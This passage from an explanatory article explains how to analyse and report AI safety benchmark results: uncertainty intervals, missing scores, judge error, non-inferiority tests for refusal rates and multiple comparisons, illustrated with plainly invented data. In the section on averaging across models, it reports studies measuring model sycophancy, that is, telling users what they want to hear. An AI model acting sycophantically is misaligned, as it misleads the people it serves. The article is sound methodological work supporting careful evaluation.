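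In one study, a scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14 runs (in medical research, a "number needed to harm" of 14). But the scaffold had been removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and its effect vanished in comparisons that kept the question format the same. A narrow interval around 7.3 points would not have revealed this. Format also had a large effect in a bias test, where models gave safe answers to 83.0% of the questions when they were multiple-choice and 99.2% when they were open-ended. The study's author had not found a major model card (a developer's published report on a model) that stated which format was used.

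### What do official guidelines ask for?

NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives details of the reporting practices:

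- The analysis should quantify uncertainty. The draft names two sources of variation, the random sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items, and warns that the analysis may not account for others, such as prompt format.
- Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The draft describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
- Evaluators should qualify their claims.

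The Princeton researchers would go further and make repeated runs mandatory instead of optional. They would also have evaluators report how much each task's results vary between runs, along with the worst outcomes.

Results for each prompt are the most valuable item to report for a paired comparison. An outsider can recompute the average effect, both intervals and the variances from a file that lists the number of failures and scored runs for each prompt in each arm. The file can omit the prompts themselves, which is useful if they are dangerous, but clustering requires a record of which prompts are related.

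The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders throughout, validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and document each change to prompts or rubrics. But it excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, and the NIST draft focuses on capabilities, so an evaluator comparing refusal rates has to adapt both.

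### A single figure or a range?

Manski objects to "incredible certitude", his term for drawing exact conclusions from assumptions that few people would believe if they saw them. A figure of −24.7 points looks equally reliable whether the evaluator read every unscored response or dropped them all.

The usual objection to reporting a wide range is that it doesn't settle whether to release the model, and someone has to decide. Manski retells a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast, and Johnson replied that ranges are for cattle. Readers may also ignore a range, or a developer and a critic may each quote the end that suits them.

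An evaluator who reports a single figure can also try several analyses and publish the most flattering one. A range is often enough to settle the decision. If every value in it would lead to the same choice, the reader doesn't need the stronger assumptions. Otherwise, the choice depends on an assumption, and the person choosing should know which one.

A layered report addresses both concerns. It starts with the result under the weakest assumptions the evaluator finds credible, then adds one assumption at a time and shows how much each narrows the answer. Evaluators should choose the layers before seeing the results so they can't pick a convenient stopping point.

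Suppose that 30 of the 1,500 baseline runs and 45 of the 1,500 intervention runs in the invented data have no score. Each prompt is missing at most one score per arm, and the missing scores are spread evenly over the hidden groups. The judge scored 735 of the other 1,470 baseline runs (50.0%) and 368 of the other 1,455 intervention runs (25.3%) as failures. People who didn't know the arm or the judge's verdict then labelled 200 randomly chosen scored runs from each arm and agreed with the judge every time. The Wilson interval for the share of wrong verdicts in each arm still extends up to 1.9%.

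| Assumption added | Average effect, in points | 95% interval for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts are a fair sample, and at most 1.9% of verdicts in each arm are wrong | −30.1 to −17.8 | −33.2 to −14.7 |
| Every verdict is correct | −26.5 to −21.5 | −29.6 to −18.3 |
| Unscored runs fail as often as scored runs of the same prompt | −24.7 | −27.8 to −21.6 |
| The odds ratio is the same for every prompt | −24.7, and no prompt got worse | Odds ratio: about 0.21 to 0.30 |

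The first two rows do not depend on any assumption about the unscored runs. The first interval is calculated as if the 1.9% limit were correct. To get 95% coverage overall, the evaluator would have to use stricter limits for both the judge's errors and the sampling error.

A developer who requires a fall of at least 10 points can approve the intervention on the first row alone. One who requires 20 points needs the third row, which depends on an assumption about 75 unscored runs. The developer could first check that assumption by having someone read whatever text those runs produced. The last row adds a much stronger claim about individual prompts, and most readers should want evidence before accepting it.

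### How to claim "no worse"

Developers often also want to claim that an intervention doesn't make the model refuse more harmless requests. A non-significant difference can't support this claim, because a small enough test will usually produce one even if refusals have risen. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* found that most safety papers don't distinguish "no significant difference" from "no meaningful difference".

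A non-inferiority test can support a claim that one model is no worse than another. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, which is the largest rise in failures that would be acceptable, and makes the claim only if the whole 95% interval for the rise lies below that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the estimated rise in refusals is 0.5, with an interval from −1.5 to +2.5. The rise isn't significant, but the evaluator still can't claim "no worse" because a rise of more than 2 points remains plausible.

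The evaluator can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin, here between −2 and +2. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5% level, corresponds to using a 90% interval.

Lyu and Rahmani found that the refusal rate on toxic prompts was 0.24 points higher with the rule-based labels, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.59. They rightly don't claim equivalence, because they had set no margin. If they had chosen a margin of 1 point in advance, they could have claimed equivalence for those 655 prompts across training runs, but not for new prompts.

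The margin should reflect the harm that a rise in refusals of harmless requests would cause. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one of the kind tested. For each harmful request, a 2-point rise would add 20 refusals, while the invented intervention would prevent 0.247 harmful answers. That is about 80 added refusals for every harmful answer prevented, so a 2-point margin may be far too wide.

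Smaller margins require more prompts. If each harmless prompt has a 5% chance of being refused in either arm and runs five times per arm, an evaluator needs about 370 prompts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin, and about 1,490 with a 1-point margin.

Poor measurement makes a "no worse" claim easier to establish, whereas it usually makes improvements harder to find. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.5 and are the same in both arms, a true rise of 3 points will look like a rise of 1.5 points and pass a 2-point margin. Adding prompts that the model never refuses has a similar effect. A "no worse" claim therefore needs a description of the prompts and the results of a human check of the judge.

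### Many models or harm categories

An evaluator who tests an intervention on four models and five harm categories makes 20 comparisons. If the intervention has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give p < 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons and a 5% error rate, each p-value must be below 0.25%, and each interval extends 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and finds more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is often more useful for a broad screen of categories that will be tested again, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the findings rather than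 the chance of any false positive.

Category results are much less precise than the total. If the 300 invented prompts were split into ten categories of 30, each with the same mix of baselines, each category's interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate, or 15 after a Bonferroni correction. An evaluator should therefore name one main comparison in advance and label the others exploratory.

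A developer who claims that an intervention is no worse in any category doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because every category has to pass its own test. But even if the intervention changes nothing and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. Raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% takes about twice as many prompts per category.

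Averages over several models can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the scaffolding study, all three scaffolds improved the average result on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But with one of them, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. The author also found that, at the preregistered margin, one scaffold was equivalent to using the models directly, but called that aggregate result misleading. Reports should list each model's results separately, even if the main claim is about the average.

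Trying many versions of an intervention creates the same problem as testing many categories. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained models while adding an internal signal associated with sycophancy at various strengths. To check whether that signal did more than a random one, they averaged over three matched strengths instead of picking the lowest sycophancy score. Evaluators who pick the best version should measure it again on new prompts, since part of its lead is probably luck.

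### A model report

For the invented data, with the missing scores and the human check described above, the main paragraph could read:

> The intervention lowered the average failure rate by between 17.8 and 30.1 percentage points (95% interval 14.7 to 33.2). This range holds whatever the outcomes of the 75 unscored runs, provided that no more than 1.9% of the judge's verdicts in each arm are wrong. If all verdicts are correct and unscored runs fail as often as scored runs of the same prompt, the rate fell from 50.0% to 25.3%, or by 24.7 points (95% interval 21.6 to 27.8). The intervals apply to new prompts from the population that the 300 test prompts represent. The test did not establish whether the intervention raised the failure rate on any individual prompt.

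The table underneath would give the details, here with an extra column explaining what each one is for.

| Item | Invented result | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and runs | n = 300, K = 5 per arm | Whether the test could have missed rare failures |
| Failure rates | 50.0% at baseline, 25.3% with the intervention | The ratio of the rates and their odds ratio |
| Average effect, new prompts | −24.7 points (−27.8 to −21.6) | Whether the interval suits a release decision |
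| Average effect, tested prompts | −24.7 points (−27.7 to −21.7) | How much the choice of prompts adds to the uncertainty |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.190 at baseline, 0.155 with the intervention | Whether more runs would help |
| Between-prompt variance of failure rates | 0.060 at baseline, 0.034 with the intervention | How much the prompts differ in each arm |
| Between-prompt variance of effects | 0.0056, a standard deviation of 7.5 points | Whether the average describes most prompts |
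| Correlation between the arms' failure shares | 0.55 | Whether the interval takes account of pairing |
| Unscored runs | 30 at baseline (2.0%), 45 with the intervention (3.0%) | The worst-case range |
| Human check of the judge | 200 runs per arm, with 100 and 51 failures and no disagreements | How many errors the check could have missed |
| Independence | Unrelated prompts, caching off, both arms interleaved | Which intervals would fail if runs were linked |

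Readers need both failure rates to interpret relative figures. For example, Wang and colleagues summarize the gains in refusal under user pressure as 22.2% for one model and 41.1% for another, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

Reporting the variances lets readers plan the next test. Here, doubling the number of prompts would lower the standard error from 1.6 to about 1.1 points, and doubling the runs per prompt would lower it to about 1.2. If writing prompts is expensive, more runs are the better choice. The variance of the effects also distinguishes this intervention from the invented filter, which has almost the same average effect but works on half the prompts. The table's value for that variance, 0.0056, is a rough estimate. With 300 prompts, the true standard deviation of the effects could be anywhere from zero to about 13 points.

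The judge made no mistakes in the human-checked sample, but only 51 of the 200 intervention runs in it were failures, so its sensitivity in that arm could be as low as 93%.

Evaluators should state their independence assumptions. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent draws would, especially for agents, and that standard methods then substantially understate the uncertainty. The new-prompts interval in the table allows for correlation between runs of the same prompt, but the tested-prompts interval and the split between the variances assume those runs are independent. A short methods note should also give the model version, temperature, dates and answer format so that others can repeat the test.
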